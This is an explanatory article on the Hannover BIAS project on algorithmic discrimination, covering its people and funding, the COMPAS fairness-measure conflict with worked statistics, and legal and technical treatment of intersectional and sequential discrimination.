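# The BIAS project on algorithmic discrimination: L3S Research Center, Leibniz University Hannover and the Volkswagen Foundation

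## The project: its question, its people and its funding

BIAS was a research project at Leibniz University Hannover in which philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists studied discrimination by computer programs. The name stands for "Bias and Discrimination in Big Data and Algorithmic Processing", and the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, funded the work. Freie Universität Berlin's *BIAS* states the question the three disciplines shared: how can big data analysis and algorithmic decisions meet standards of unbiased attitudes and non-discriminatory practice? The question arose because scholars had not settled what "bias" and "discrimination" should mean for artificial intelligence (AI), and did not know which technical remedies were both possible and justified.

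An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that is based wholly or partly on a computer's prediction. Examples include whether a bank grants a loan, whether an applicant gets an interview and how a judge sentences an offender. The prediction often comes from a classifier, a program that learns from past cases, called training data, to sort new cases into classes such as "high risk" and "low risk". The classifier derives its own sorting rule from patterns in the training data that predict the outcome, so a fault in that data can carry over into new decisions.

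This happened in 2015 with Google's new Photos app, which tags pictures automatically. It labelled a black couple as gorillas, and Google said it was "appalled", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. In *Big Data, Machine Learning*, the project's three philosophers, Dietmar Hübner, Uljana Feest and Mathias Frisch, attribute the error to unrepresentative training data, which contained too few photographs of African Americans. They add that a program trained on too few photographs of white people would mistake white people for dogs or seals. Knowing the cause did not enable Google to fix the error. The company deleted the category "gorillas" instead, and eight years later the app still could not find the animal, according to The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023).

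Hübner, Feest and Frisch regard this as an easy case, because everyone agreed that the label was wrong. They find it much harder to say what should happen when a program reproduces a pattern that really exists in society. Their example is word embeddings, programs that turn words into lists of numbers so that related words lie close together. From ordinary texts, such a program learns that king relates to queen as man relates to woman, but also that computer programmer relates to housekeeper in the same way. The second result comes from decades of stereotypes in the texts, not from a gap that more data would fill. An internet search that relies on word embeddings could put women programmers at a disadvantage and so help the pattern persist.

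In the project's title, "bias" is a broader term than "discrimination". In machine learning it traditionally means a model's assumptions, such as a preference for the simplest explanation, which are uncontroversial. For decisions about people, *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a leaning for or against a person or group, especially one that people consider unfair. Discrimination in the legal sense also requires a link to a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, ethnic origin or age on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The link can be hard to see. Suppose that aggressive drivers like red cars, so an insurer's program charges every owner of a red car more. If members of an ethnic minority also like red cars, they will pay more as a group, although the program never used their ethnic origin.

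Debiasing means changing a classifier's data, training or output to reduce unequal results between groups. Hübner, Feest and Frisch describe the difficulty as doing this without weakening the predictions so much that they become useless.

### Three disciplines and one decision process

The project divided these problems by discipline, as L3S's *Ethical and legal standards for artificial intelligence* describes. The philosophers analysed the concepts of bias, discrimination and fairness in AI. The lawyers examined whether data protection, consumer, competition and anti-discrimination law adequately reflect these concepts. The computer scientists built methods for detecting discrimination and for remedying it through debiasing.

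The participants expected different things of each other. Bodo Rosenhahn, a computer scientist, explained in the Volkswagen Foundation's *The hidden bias in AI* that his part was to choose good training methods and set the mathematical constraints under which a program decides. Those constraints can conflict, so preventing one kind of discrimination can create another for a different group. He hoped that the ethicists and lawyers would supply "some moral guidelines and rules". Hübner, a philosopher whose team was to work out such rules and weigh them against each other, warned that ideas of fairness change with time and context and that clear definitions take a long time to reach. Eirini Ntoutsi, also a computer scientist, found such a broad concept unfamiliar, but said the project had taught her how concretely her design decisions can affect people.

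Christian Heinze, speaking for the lawyers, pointed to indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A program that rejects every applicant who does not want to work full-time does not use sex as a criterion, but it affects women more because most part-time workers are women. Heinze said such discrimination often goes unnoticed in private companies because the rule seems neutral.

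According to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Volkswagen Foundation project*, the group also held a "shared conviction" that the whole system of computer predictions and human decisions must be free of bias. A fair algorithm alone is not enough, because many classifiers produce a score, and a person or an institution must still choose the score at which a bank refuses a loan. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a report on NoBIAS, a European doctoral network to which several of the same researchers belonged, states that turning a continuous score into a yes-or-no decision can bring in new bias even after engineers have corrected both the data and the algorithm. Hübner went further in the Volkswagen Foundation's article, saying that in some cases there are sound ethical reasons to use no algorithm at all, for instance where nobody can follow how it arrives at its results.

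### The participants and L3S

Hübner, who led the project, is professor of practical philosophy in Hannover and focuses on the ethics of science. Feest and Frisch also work there. Feest studies the philosophy of the social sciences, including how psychologists conceive of and study implicit biases, and Frisch studies the philosophy of science, including climate science. Heinze and Tina Krügel, who both worked at the university's Institute for Legal Informatics, represented law. The computer scientists were Ntoutsi, Rosenhahn, Wolfgang Nejdl and Arjun Roy, a doctoral researcher in Ntoutsi's group.

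Nejdl directs the L3S Research Center, an AI institute that Leibniz University Hannover runs jointly with the Technische Universität Braunschweig. It began in 2001 as the Learning Lab Lower Saxony, became known for its research on the web, and now has around 200 researchers, according to L3S's *Excellent Research Made in Lower Saxony*. Most are computer scientists or come from neighbouring subjects such as law, philosophy and sociology. L3S names Krügel, Heinze, Ntoutsi, Nejdl and Rosenhahn as its lead researchers in BIAS. BIAS was not solely an L3S project, because the philosophers, including the head of the project, came from the university's Institute of Philosophy.

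Two of the five left Hannover during the project. Heinze took a chair in Heidelberg in 2020 and moved to Cologne in 2025, as Heinze's *Lebenslauf* (2025) shows. Ntoutsi moved to Freie Universität Berlin in 2021 and to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich in August 2022, but remained a member of L3S, according to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Prof. Eirini Ntoutsi*.

Her group's share of the project is the easiest to trace because the AIML research group's *BIAS* lists its topics and publications. The group worked on data in which one outcome is rare, on fairness when the data change over time, and on debiasing methods that people can understand. Roy also spoke about multi-dimensional discrimination at a Volkswagen Foundation conference in October 2022. This kind of discrimination involves more than one protected attribute and is the subject of a joint law and computer science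 paper.

### The grant and the dates

The Volkswagen Foundation made the mix of disciplines a condition of funding. Its programme directors recalled in an interview with Jones (*We Need Interdisciplinary Cooperation on Equal Terms*) that engineers at a robotics workshop the foundation sponsored in 2016 had asked for help from ethics, law and the social sciences. A week-long meeting with about 50 researchers followed in 2017, and in November of that year the foundation's board set up a funding line, "Artificial Intelligence and the Society of the Future". Applicants had to show that their disciplines would work together as equals.

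The Volkswagen Foundation's *Five Projects Approved in "Artificial Intelligence" Funding Initiative* lists BIAS among five projects that were to share around 7 million euros, with about 1.4 million for Hannover. The final grant was 1,609,100 euros, according to the foundation's project database entry, *Bias and Discrimination in Big Data and Algorithmic Processing*. That is about 4.5 per cent of the 35.9 million euros that the whole funding line paid out, according to the foundation's *AI & Society*.

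The project's dates differ between sources. The foundation's database lists it as running from 1 January 2019 to 31 January 2024 and marks it as finished. L3S's *Bias and Discrimination in Big Data and Algorithmic Processing* gives 1 September 2019 to 30 September 2023. Ntoutsi's two later universities both give 1 December 2018 to 30 November 2022, while her research group puts the start and end of the funding about eighteen days later. None of these sources explains the differences. The funder's record is the natural one to follow for the grant as a whole.

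### NoBIAS and the other BIAS

Two other European projects have confusingly similar names. One of them, NoBIAS ("Artificial Intelligence without Bias"), was a training network for 15 doctoral researchers, funded by the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme and coordinated from Hannover, according to CORDIS's *Fair algorithms for artificial intelligence*. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *NoBIAS*, it brought together eight organisations and ran from January 2020 to December 2024. Ntoutsi, Nejdl, Heinze and Krügel took part in both BIAS and NoBIAS.

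NoBIAS had a different plan from BIAS, dividing its work by the stages of a decision into bias in the data, in the algorithms and in the results. Its doctoral researchers came from computer science, data science, law and social science. The list does not name philosophy, which was the lead discipline in BIAS. One of the researchers did long ethnographic fieldwork on how bias arises. Another examined whether data protection law allows engineers to process personal data for debiasing, according to the CORDIS report on the first two years.

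The second project is called BIAS, in full "Mitigating Diversity Biases of AI in the Labor Market", and deals only with hiring. According to *BIAS*, from the Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH), the project's partners compile lists of words and concepts that reveal prejudice in language models. They are also developing a tool called the Debiaser. Leiden University's *eLaw hosts second co-creation workshop of the BIAS project* (2023) describes a workshop on the tool's requirements. Only the name and the general theme connect the project with the Hannover group.

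### The 2020 survey

The overlap with NoBIAS matters most for the survey by Ntoutsi and colleagues. Its 23 authors include four of the BIAS lead researchers (Ntoutsi, Nejdl, Krügel and Heinze) and two employees of SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, but none of the three philosophers. The AIML research group lists the survey under BIAS, but L3S's *Fairness instead of prejudice* describes it as a first study of NoBIAS, and the survey's acknowledgement credits only NoBIAS. It is safest to treat it as NoBIAS work by people who also belonged to BIAS. It still shows how the lawyers and computer scientists saw the field early in the project.

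The survey begins with how bias gets into data. Deleting a protected attribute does not remove the bias, because other features can be correlated with that attribute. In US cities, for example, neighbourhood often indicates race. Keeping the attribute may even help, since engineers can use it to design a fair model. Groups can also be over-represented or under-represented in the data, and decisions based on such data can make the imbalance worse. Black people, for example, are over-represented in records of drug arrests. But an uneven distribution is not always a fault. Lung cancer has different causes and risk factors in women and men, and evening out the numbers in a data set would hide medical facts.

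Engineers can intervene at three points. They can change the training data, for instance by giving some cases more weight. They can make fairness part of what the program is trained to optimize, as Ntoutsi's group did with its boosting algorithms. Or they can correct the finished model, for instance by reversing borderline predictions.

The first of these runs into a legal problem that technical researchers easily overlook. Engineers often need to know people's ethnic origin to correct for it, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often requires explicit consent for that. Ntoutsi and colleagues say it is arguable that the regulation's exception for substantial public interest could cover debiasing.

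People who suspect discrimination must produce initial evidence that they were treated worse on a prohibited ground, but private companies normally need not give reasons for their decisions. Even when someone has such evidence, a company can defend unequal treatment if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. According to the survey, it is unclear whether a company could succeed simply by arguing that its program makes economically sound decisions.

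They also could not say which debiasing methods work best. The methods are hard to compare because they suit different kinds of model and rely on different notions of fairness. The survey lists more than 20 definitions of fairness in computer science alone. Some consider only the predictions and require each group to receive the same share of favourable ones. Others compare the predictions with what later happened and require the errors to fall equally on each group. A program can meet one definition and fail another, and the project's philosophers examined this difficulty in the case of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for American courts.

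## Which measure of fairness? The philosophers' analysis of COMPAS

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The American company Northpointe developed it in the late 1990s to help correctional services plan and manage cases, not to guide sentencing, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Judges in parts of the United States have since used it for decisions from sentencing to parole. The program turns answers to a questionnaire on topics including family background, social surroundings, schooling and work into scores from 1 to 10, and skin colour is not among its inputs. It computes separate scores for any new offence within two years, for violent offences and for misconduct before trial, according to *A Primer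 on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026).

Hübner, Feest and Frisch made COMPAS the main example in *Big Data, Machine Learning*, which presents the project to readers of Hannover's university magazine. The article probably appeared in issue 3/4 of 2021. Its pages are headed "Wissenschaftsreflexion" (reflection on science), the theme that Barlösius and Wilholt (2021) introduced in that issue with *Was ist, was will und wozu braucht es Wissenschaftsreflexion?*.

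### The charge and the reply

In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published "Machine Bias". They obtained the COMPAS scores of about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked how many faced new charges within two years, the same benchmark COMPAS relies on. They concluded that the program was "biased against blacks". Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to receive a higher-risk label and then not reoffend, as *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) reports. The opposite mistake, a lower-risk label followed by another crime, was more common among white defendants.

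Northpointe rejected the charge, pointing out that a "high risk" label was about equally reliable for both groups. The counts that Hübner, Feest and Frisch took from ProPublica's analysis show that both sides had calculated correctly.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffended (true positives) | 505 | 1,369 |
| High risk, did not reoffend (false positives) | 349 | 805 |
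| Low risk, reoffended (false negatives) | 461 | 532 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend (true negatives) | 1,139 | 990 |

COMPAS's false positive and false negative rates both disadvantaged black defendants. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend whom COMPAS had rated as high risk. It was 23 per cent for white defendants (349 of 1,488) and 45 per cent for black defendants (805 of 1,795). The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS had rated as low risk. It was 48 per cent for white defendants (461 of 966) and 28 per cent for black defendants (532 of 1,901).

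The positive predictive value is the share of defendants with a high-risk label who reoffended. It was 59 per cent for white defendants (505 of 854) and 63 per cent for black defendants (1,369 of 2,174).

Computer scientists have built a fairness measure on each of these figures:

| Fairness measure | What must be equal | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | 23% | 45% |
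| Equal opportunity | False negative rate | 48% | 28% |
| Equalized odds | Both of these error rates | 23% and 48% | 45% and 28% |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | 59% | 63% |

COMPAS clearly fails the first three and comes close to meeting the fourth. It also fails statistical parity, which the magazine article leaves out. It labelled 35 per cent of white defendants and 59 per cent of black defendants high-risk.

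### Why the measures conflict

Hübner, Feest and Frisch write that when two groups have different base rates, it is mathematically impossible to meet the obvious demand that all these figures be roughly equal for both. The base rates differed in Broward County, where, according to the table, 966 of 2,454 white defendants (39 per cent) and 1,901 of 3,696 black defendants (51 per cent) reoffended.

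The reason takes only a few steps. Call the base rate p, the false positive rate FPR, the false negative rate FNR and the positive predictive value PPV. In a group of N people, pN will reoffend, and the program correctly flags a share of 1 − FNR of them. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by the (1 − p)N who will not reoffend gives:

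FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose an engineer gives both groups the same positive predictive value, 60 per cent, and the same false negative rate, 40 per cent. The product of the last two factors is then 0.4 for both groups. The first factor depends only on the base rate, and is 0.65 for white defendants and 1.06 for black defendants. The false positive rates must therefore be 26 per cent for white defendants and 42 per cent for black defendants.

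Equalizing the error rates instead makes the positive predictive values unequal. If both groups have a false positive rate of 30 per cent and a false negative rate of 40 per cent, the positive predictive value is 56 per cent for white defendants and 68 per cent for black defendants. A judge would then have to give a "high risk" rating less weight if the defendant is white.

The gap in false positive rates was larger than the difference in base rates alone would produce. With equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate for black defendants would have been 1.6 times the rate for white defendants, but in Broward County it was 1.9 times. The rest of the gap arose because COMPAS missed a much smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones. Its slightly higher predictive value for black defendants partly offset this effect.

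The impossibility has two exceptions. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the program never flags anyone wrongly, since the positive predictive value is then 100 per cent and the false positive rate zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. Neither exception helps much with predictions of crime.

Giving the decision back to people would not help either. The derivation does not depend on a computer, so the same conflict would appear if someone tabulated human judges' predictions in the same way. Hübner, Feest and Frisch warn readers not to take COMPAS as proof that algorithms are useless. Legal scholars often cite the case as if it were settled. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) introduces COMPAS as a "notorious example" of a system with discriminatory effects, and only then mentions Northpointe's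 denial and the statisticians' point that standards of fairness can be incompatible.

### Context and history, or a single criterion

Someone therefore has to choose a measure. Hübner, Feest and Frisch hold, without recommending one, that the choice depends on what the prediction is used for, in this case prison sentences, and on history, especially the consequences of centuries of slavery and oppression of black people in the United States. Hübner has also argued that one must know what causes the correlation between race and reoffending before judging which statistical standard is morally adequate.

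Such reasoning can lead to equalized odds for sentencing programs, which the law review note *Reprogramming Fairness* proposes on the model of affirmative action in university admissions. As calculated above, the reliability of a label would then vary with race. Equal error rates can also be worthless in themselves. COMPAS could have raised the white false positive rate to the black one just by giving a high-risk label to another 318 white defendants who did not reoffend, and no black defendant would have gained anything.

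In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, the Cologne philosopher Hinsch (2026) recognizes only one formal criterion of procedural fairness: predictions must be equally reliable across groups. In 2023, Hinsch had still treated the rates at which a program correctly recognizes positive and negative cases as an appropriate index of fairness. Hinsch is partly concerned that if several measures count as equally valid, developers can go "fairness shopping" and certify themselves under the European Union's AI Act with whichever measure suits their business.

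The argument depends on what the decision-maker knows. A false positive rate describes people who will not reoffend, but a judge who knew who they were would not need a prediction. To avoid this problem, one can multiply the rate by the share of the group who will not reoffend, which gives the risk that a randomly chosen member will be a false positive. In Broward County that risk was 14 per cent for white defendants and 22 per cent for black defendants. Hinsch considers this figure meaningful but not the best estimate, because it leaves out the label. He follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that an estimate about an individual should use all the available evidence. Once the label is known, the relevant figure is the share of high-risk labels that turn out wrong, which was 41 per cent for white defendants and 37 per cent for black defendants. By this measure, COMPAS did not put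 black defendants at a disadvantage.

Hinsch considers the objection that people may know things about themselves that others do not. An airline passenger who knows that he carries no bomb can take the false positive rate as his own risk of a false alarm. Hinsch replies that security staff cannot be required to always act on what passengers know about themselves. He adds that in matters such as creditworthiness, the applicant is no more certain than the bank.

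Unequal error rates, then, do not prove unfairness. When base rates differ and predictions are equally reliable, the error rates have to differ, so one still has to check the predictive values to find out whether the procedure is at fault.

This is persuasive for a judge who has a labelled defendant in court, but less so for a legislature deciding whether to introduce the program. Nobody has a label at that point, and the 14 and 22 per cent are the figures the legislature would want to know.

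The quality of the outcome data is a bigger problem. Hinsch assumes reliable and representative data, but ProPublica and Northpointe both counted new charges, not new crimes. If the police charge black people more readily for the same conduct, some black defendants counted as reoffending behaved no differently from white defendants counted as not reoffending. The predictive value for black defendants would then look better than it is. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* similarly notes that a program that is not itself racially biased can still reflect racial bias in the justice system. Choosing predictive parity does not avoid Hübner's question about causes, because the answer determines whether the predictive values mean anything.

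The two positions are closer than they first appear, because Hinsch treats the effects on groups as a matter of distributive justice, which is separate from procedural fairness but also binding. Burdens must be proportionate, including for the worst-off people who bear them, and the overall distribution in society must be just. Context and history matter to these judgments. The positions still differ on whether ProPublica's gap counts as discrimination. On Hinsch's view, a program with COMPAS's error rates might not be discriminatory, and anyone who objected to those rates would have to argue about whether the burdens are proportionate. Hinsch thinks philosophy can't supply a threshold for that, and that a fair political process must ultimately settle it.

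### Would a white defendant have received the same score?

Group statistics cannot show whether the program treated a particular defendant fairly. To illustrate individual treatment, the Volkswagen Foundation describes a case that Hübner found disconcerting. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old black woman, received a score of 8 after a bicycle theft, while a man with convictions for other thefts and more serious crimes received a 3. The foundation's article calls skin colour the obvious difference between them. But any two people differ in many ways, so comparing one pair cannot show which difference affected the scores.

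A better comparison would be between a person and the same person with a different skin colour. Computer scientists call this counterfactual fairness. A prediction is fair in this sense if it would have been the same had the protected attribute been different. Hübner, Feest and Frisch find the idea intuitively convincing but ask what exactly one is supposed to imagine.

If only the skin colour changes, the score cannot change, because COMPAS never receives that information. Any program that leaves out the protected attribute would pass this test, however unequal its results. If, more realistically, a white defendant would also have had different schooling, income and neighbourhood, the score may well change. But these features probably help to predict reoffending, so the three philosophers leave open whether the difference is discrimination or a correct use of relevant facts.

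Part of the difficulty is technical. Saying what else would have been different requires a causal model, and experts may disagree about which model is right. *Introduction to the special section on bias and fairness in AI* (Calders, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Chris Russell and colleagues showing that a classifier can be approximately fair under several competing causal models at once, so an engineer need not know which is right. But whichever models are used, someone must still decide whether schooling may count, which is a moral question.

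Word embeddings raise the same problem in a milder form. Texts that link programming with men reflect a real pattern, and a defendant's answers about school and neighbourhood may be just as accurate. In both cases, accurate data carry the effects of past injustice into the prediction. Hübner, Feest and Frisch point out that removing such variables from COMPAS could also remove information that the forecast needs. In law, this is a question of indirect discrimination.

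### The reasons a court must give

Hübner, Feest and Frisch also see a problem, unrelated to balance between groups, when a prediction helps to justify a prison sentence. Programs produced by machine learning are usually "black boxes", meaning that nobody can readily tell which features a prediction rests on, so the court cannot say which characteristics of the defendant led to it. They find it understandable that European data protection law refers to a "right to explanation", but think its reach needs careful study in each field of use.

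Eric Loomis's case brought the issue before American courts. According to *The Problem of Opacity* (2020), the judge who sentenced Loomis had relied on COMPAS, and the appeal almost reached the US Supreme Court. In common law systems, higher courts look for errors in a judge's reasons, and failing to give reasons can itself be a ground of appeal. If part of the reasoning is a score nobody can analyze, the higher court has little to examine.

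The immediate obstacle with COMPAS is commercial secrecy. Northpointe refuses to reveal how the program weighs the answers, as *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes, so outsiders can judge it only by its results. A legislature could end this secrecy by requiring disclosure, but that would not make a complex machine-learned model understandable.

Hübner's 2021 article "Two Kinds of Discrimination in AI-Based Penal Decision-Making" covers the conflict between statistical measures and a second kind of discrimination, which concerns what Hübner calls discursive fairness. Discursive fairness applies when people base decisions on empirical evidence. According to Calders and colleagues, the core question is what reasons a judge must provide for each decision to grant or deny parole. A program could satisfy any statistical measure and still not provide such reasons.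 A prisoner who hears only that the score was 8 learns the result of the assessment but gets no reason that he or she could dispute.

The article belongs to a special section that grew out of a September 2020 workshop. The workshop's guiding question was almost word for word that of BIAS, and Ntoutsi and Rosenhahn were among the section's five editors. In their introduction, the editors credit NoBIAS for Ntoutsi's share of the work and do not mention a BIAS grant. Hübner's article is also missing from the AIML research group's list of BIAS publications, but that list covers the computer scientists' side of the project and includes no papers by the three philosophers.

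### Should courts punish on the basis of predictions?

Hübner accepts that in some fields it may be right to use no algorithm. Sabera (2025), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, goes further and argues that courts and police should not base punishment or policing on algorithmic predictions, however fair the statistics. Sabera bases this argument on a right to be treated as an individual, taken from the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson. This right requires others to see a person's past decisions as that person's own and to recognize that he or she can still reflect and decide differently in future.

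Sabera derives from this a theory of punishment called negative retributivism, which holds that a court may punish only the guilty, and no more than they deserve for what they did. Lengthening a sentence because of a high risk score breaks this rule, since the extra time is punishment for a crime the person has not committed.

Sabera's main opponent is the philosopher Renee Jorgensen, who would allow predictions that distribute benefits and burdens fairly and rely only on factors within a person's control. Sabera doubts that such factors can be separated from the rest. The COMPAS questionnaire includes questions about how often people feel discouraged and whom they associate with, but someone who grew up in a high-crime area is more likely to have friends with arrest records. Jorgensen would address this by using predictions for white-collar crime but not for burglary or homicide. Sabera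 objects that lesser offences could then bring harsher treatment than violent ones.

The argument is strongest against longer sentences, where the law claims to punish a past act, and weaker for bail and parole, which depend partly on what someone will do next. Sabera would permit preventive detention in rare cases of grave danger if the suspicion rests on the person's own actions, on the grounds that posing grave harm "can be seen as a form of desert". This makes future danger part of what people deserve, which the argument had ruled out. Sabera also acknowledges that Eidelson's account allows statistical evidence if it concerns a person's own choices and leaves room for new ones.

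Sabera would still let governments use algorithms to look for the causes of crime and to plan policies on poverty and education. But a parole board that gives up COMPAS must still judge who is likely to reoffend. If the base rates differ between groups, its members' judgments will be subject to the same conflict between error rates and predictive values.

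## Discrimination on several grounds: what law and machine learning mean by it

The dispute over COMPAS concerned two groups that differ in one protected attribute. But everyone has an age, a sex and an ethnic origin. A program that gives women the same results as men, and black people the same results as white people, can still put black women at a disadvantage. *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning* (Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi, 2023) compares how lawyers and computer scientists deal with such cases. Jan Horstmann is a lawyer at Hannover's Institute for Legal Informatics.

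Discrimination on more than one ground is common. It made up about a quarter of the discrimination reported in a 2015 European survey. In a 2010 study, 14 per cent of respondents from ethnic minorities said they had experienced it in the previous year, and women reported most of these cases.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU anti-discrimination law for private employers and businesses rests mainly on four directives, which Germany implemented through its General Equal Treatment Act. The directives cover only discrimination on the grounds of racial and ethnic origin, sex, religion and belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of one of these grounds, for instance rejecting an applicant because she is a woman. Heinze's example of software that rejects everyone who wants to work part-time is indirect discrimination.

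A woman whom the software rejects can't notice this unless she knows that the rule exists and how many women and men it excluded, and only the employer has those figures.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that programs remove the signals victims used to rely on. People who discriminate often reveal it through a prejudiced attitude or an obviously unfair practice. A program has no attitude, and it may sort people into classes that do not resemble the groups the law protects. Those affected may therefore never learn that they were disadvantaged, and so have no basis for a claim.

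EU law mostly depends on such claims. Roy and colleagues mention one exception, the *Feryn* case, in which the European Court of Justice did not require an identifiable victim. But the employer in that case had publicly said it would discriminate, which a company using recruitment software is unlikely to do.

### Cumulative, intersectional and sequential discrimination

Scholars do not agree on terms for discrimination on several grounds. Roy and colleagues call all of it multi-dimensional discrimination and use a common division into three types.

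In cumulative discrimination, each ground brings its own disadvantage and the disadvantages add up. An example is a minimum height for jobs in the security sector. Women are on average shorter than men, and average height also differs between nationalities, which correlate with ethnic origin. A woman from a country where people are relatively short is therefore less likely to qualify, for two separate reasons.

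In intersectional discrimination, the grounds cannot be separated. For example, some German kindergartens have forbidden their teachers to wear headscarves, which particularly affects religious Muslim women. Most women do not wear a headscarf for religious reasons, and neither do Muslim men, so neither "women" nor "Muslims" alone describes those particularly affected.

Sequential discrimination consists of several incidents over time, on the same ground or on different ones. An older woman with a disability might be at a disadvantage in the CV review because of her sex, in the assessment because of her disability and in the interview because of her age. Lawyers usually treat separate incidents as separate cases. But in a hiring process, a court will normally look at the final rejection, so the three disadvantages will look like one case of cumulative discrimination. Engineers can instead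 examine and correct each stage.

The difference between the first two types matters most in court. Someone who misses the minimum height can sue on the ground of sex alone and have the rule fully reviewed, even if the court understates the harm. But a claimant who is disadvantaged only by the combination of grounds may fail on each ground separately.

This happened in *Parris*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2016. David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, wanted his pension scheme to provide for his male partner if Parris died first. The scheme did this only for members who had married or entered a civil partnership before they turned 60. Ireland did not recognize same-sex partnerships until he was over 60. The court found no discrimination based on sexual orientation or age alone, and held that combining the two grounds could not create a new category of discrimination.

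Otherwise the court has mostly avoided the issue. In the case about headscarves in German kindergartens, it did not consider sex discrimination because the German court had asked about a directive that covers religion but not sex.

Legislatures have moved a little further. Spain passed a law in 2022 that explicitly covers intersectional discrimination. The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of May 2023 defines it as discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground, but deals only with pay. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has since commissioned a comparison of practice in its member states, *Preventing and Combating Intersectional Discrimination in Europe* (Atrey, 2026).

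### One hundred suspects

Early work in machine learning set a separate fairness condition for each protected attribute. Roy and colleagues use an invented example to show why this is not enough. The police hold 100 suspects, and a classifier flags some of them as drug traffickers. It was trained to satisfy statistical parity for sex and for race, and it flags half of the men, half of the women, half of the black suspects and half of the white suspects.

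| | Suspects | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| White women | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Black men | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Black women | 20 | 0 | 0% |

The classifier flags all 20 white women and no white men. It flags 30 of the 60 men, so all 30 must be among the 40 black men. It flags 20 of the 40 women, so none of the women it flags are black.

Michael Kearns and colleagues named this effect "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. A white woman in the example would be in the same position as Parris. If she complained of sex discrimination, the police could answer that the program flags women no more often than men. If she complained of race discrimination, they could answer that it flags white people no more often than people of other races.

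Kearns and colleagues proposed checking every subgroup. Their measure multiplies the difference between a subgroup's rate and the overall rate by the subgroup's share of the population. For the white women, this gives 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1. The weighting keeps a few unusual cases from dominating the result, but it can also hide serious discrimination against a small minority. If the program flagged every member of a subgroup that made up 1 per cent of the suspects, the measure would be only 0.005.

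James Foulds and colleagues criticized the weighting for this reason and compared the rates of pairs of subgroups directly. They built on a rule of thumb from American employment practice, which treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as a sign of discrimination. A later measure divides the lowest subgroup rate by the highest and subtracts the result from 1. In the police example, this measure is 1, the worst possible value, but it does not show which subgroup is affected.

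If a program gives all subgroups equal rates, the larger groups have equal rates too. Checking subgroups therefore covers both cumulative and intersectional discrimination, but it does not tell them apart. Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested this in 2025. They adopted much the same division into types and gave it a mathematical form. For sex and race, the part that belongs only to the combination is:

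interaction = P(white women) − P(white men) − P(black women) + P(black men)

Here P is the share of each subgroup that receives the decision. If the interaction is zero, the effects of sex and race add up. In the police example, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0.75 = 1.75, while sex alone and race alone make no difference. By this definition, the example is purely intersectional.

Kanubala and Valera then generated artificial data on loan applications, so that they knew which kind of bias each data set contained. They found that four measures of intersectional fairness responded more strongly to additive bias than to interaction. One of them, a version of the measure by Foulds and colleagues, could not distinguish the two. An engineer who sees a high value therefore knows that some subgroup is worse off, but not whether two separate disadvantages or a single inseparable one caused it, a distinction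 that could decide a case like *Parris*.

Kanubala and Valera's definition is strict, and one of their examples does not seem to meet it. In a field experiment, employers in Germany invited women with Turkish names to interviews less often than women with German names, and invited those who also wore a headscarf even less often. The name made a difference even without the headscarf, so ethnic origin had an effect of its own. Kanubala and Valera have a separate category for such mixtures, "compounded" discrimination, and real cases may fit this category more often than they fit the pure type.

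### Correcting an unfair hiring process

For sequential discrimination, Roy and colleagues take up a measure that carries the disadvantage from earlier stages forward. If men and women are the groups compared, the score at stage t is:

S(t) = men's pass rate / women's pass rate − 1 / [(1 + S(0)) × … × (1 + S(t − 1))]

Engineers can use S(0) to account for disadvantage that existed before the process began. The example sets it to zero. In the CV review, 80 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women pass, so the score is 0.8/0.5 − 1 = 0.6. At the second stage both groups pass at the same rate, but the score is still 1 − 1/1.6 = 0.375 because equal pass rates do not correct the disparity from the first stage. To bring the score to zero at the third stage, the employer would have to accept women at 1.6 × 1.375 = 2.2 times the men's rate.

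This is more than women need to catch up. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 80 men and 50 women pass the CV review, and half of each group pass the second stage. Forty men and 25 women then come to the interview. If the employer hires 40 per cent of the men, 16 men get a job. Hiring 64 per cent of the women, 1.6 times the men's rate, would give 16 women a job too. To satisfy the score, however, the employer would have to hire 88 per cent, or 22 women. The formula counts the gap from the CV review twice, first at that stage and again at the second stage, where the gap was not closed. The measure is designed to penalize early discrimination, and it is better suited to warning an employer than to setting a hiring rate.

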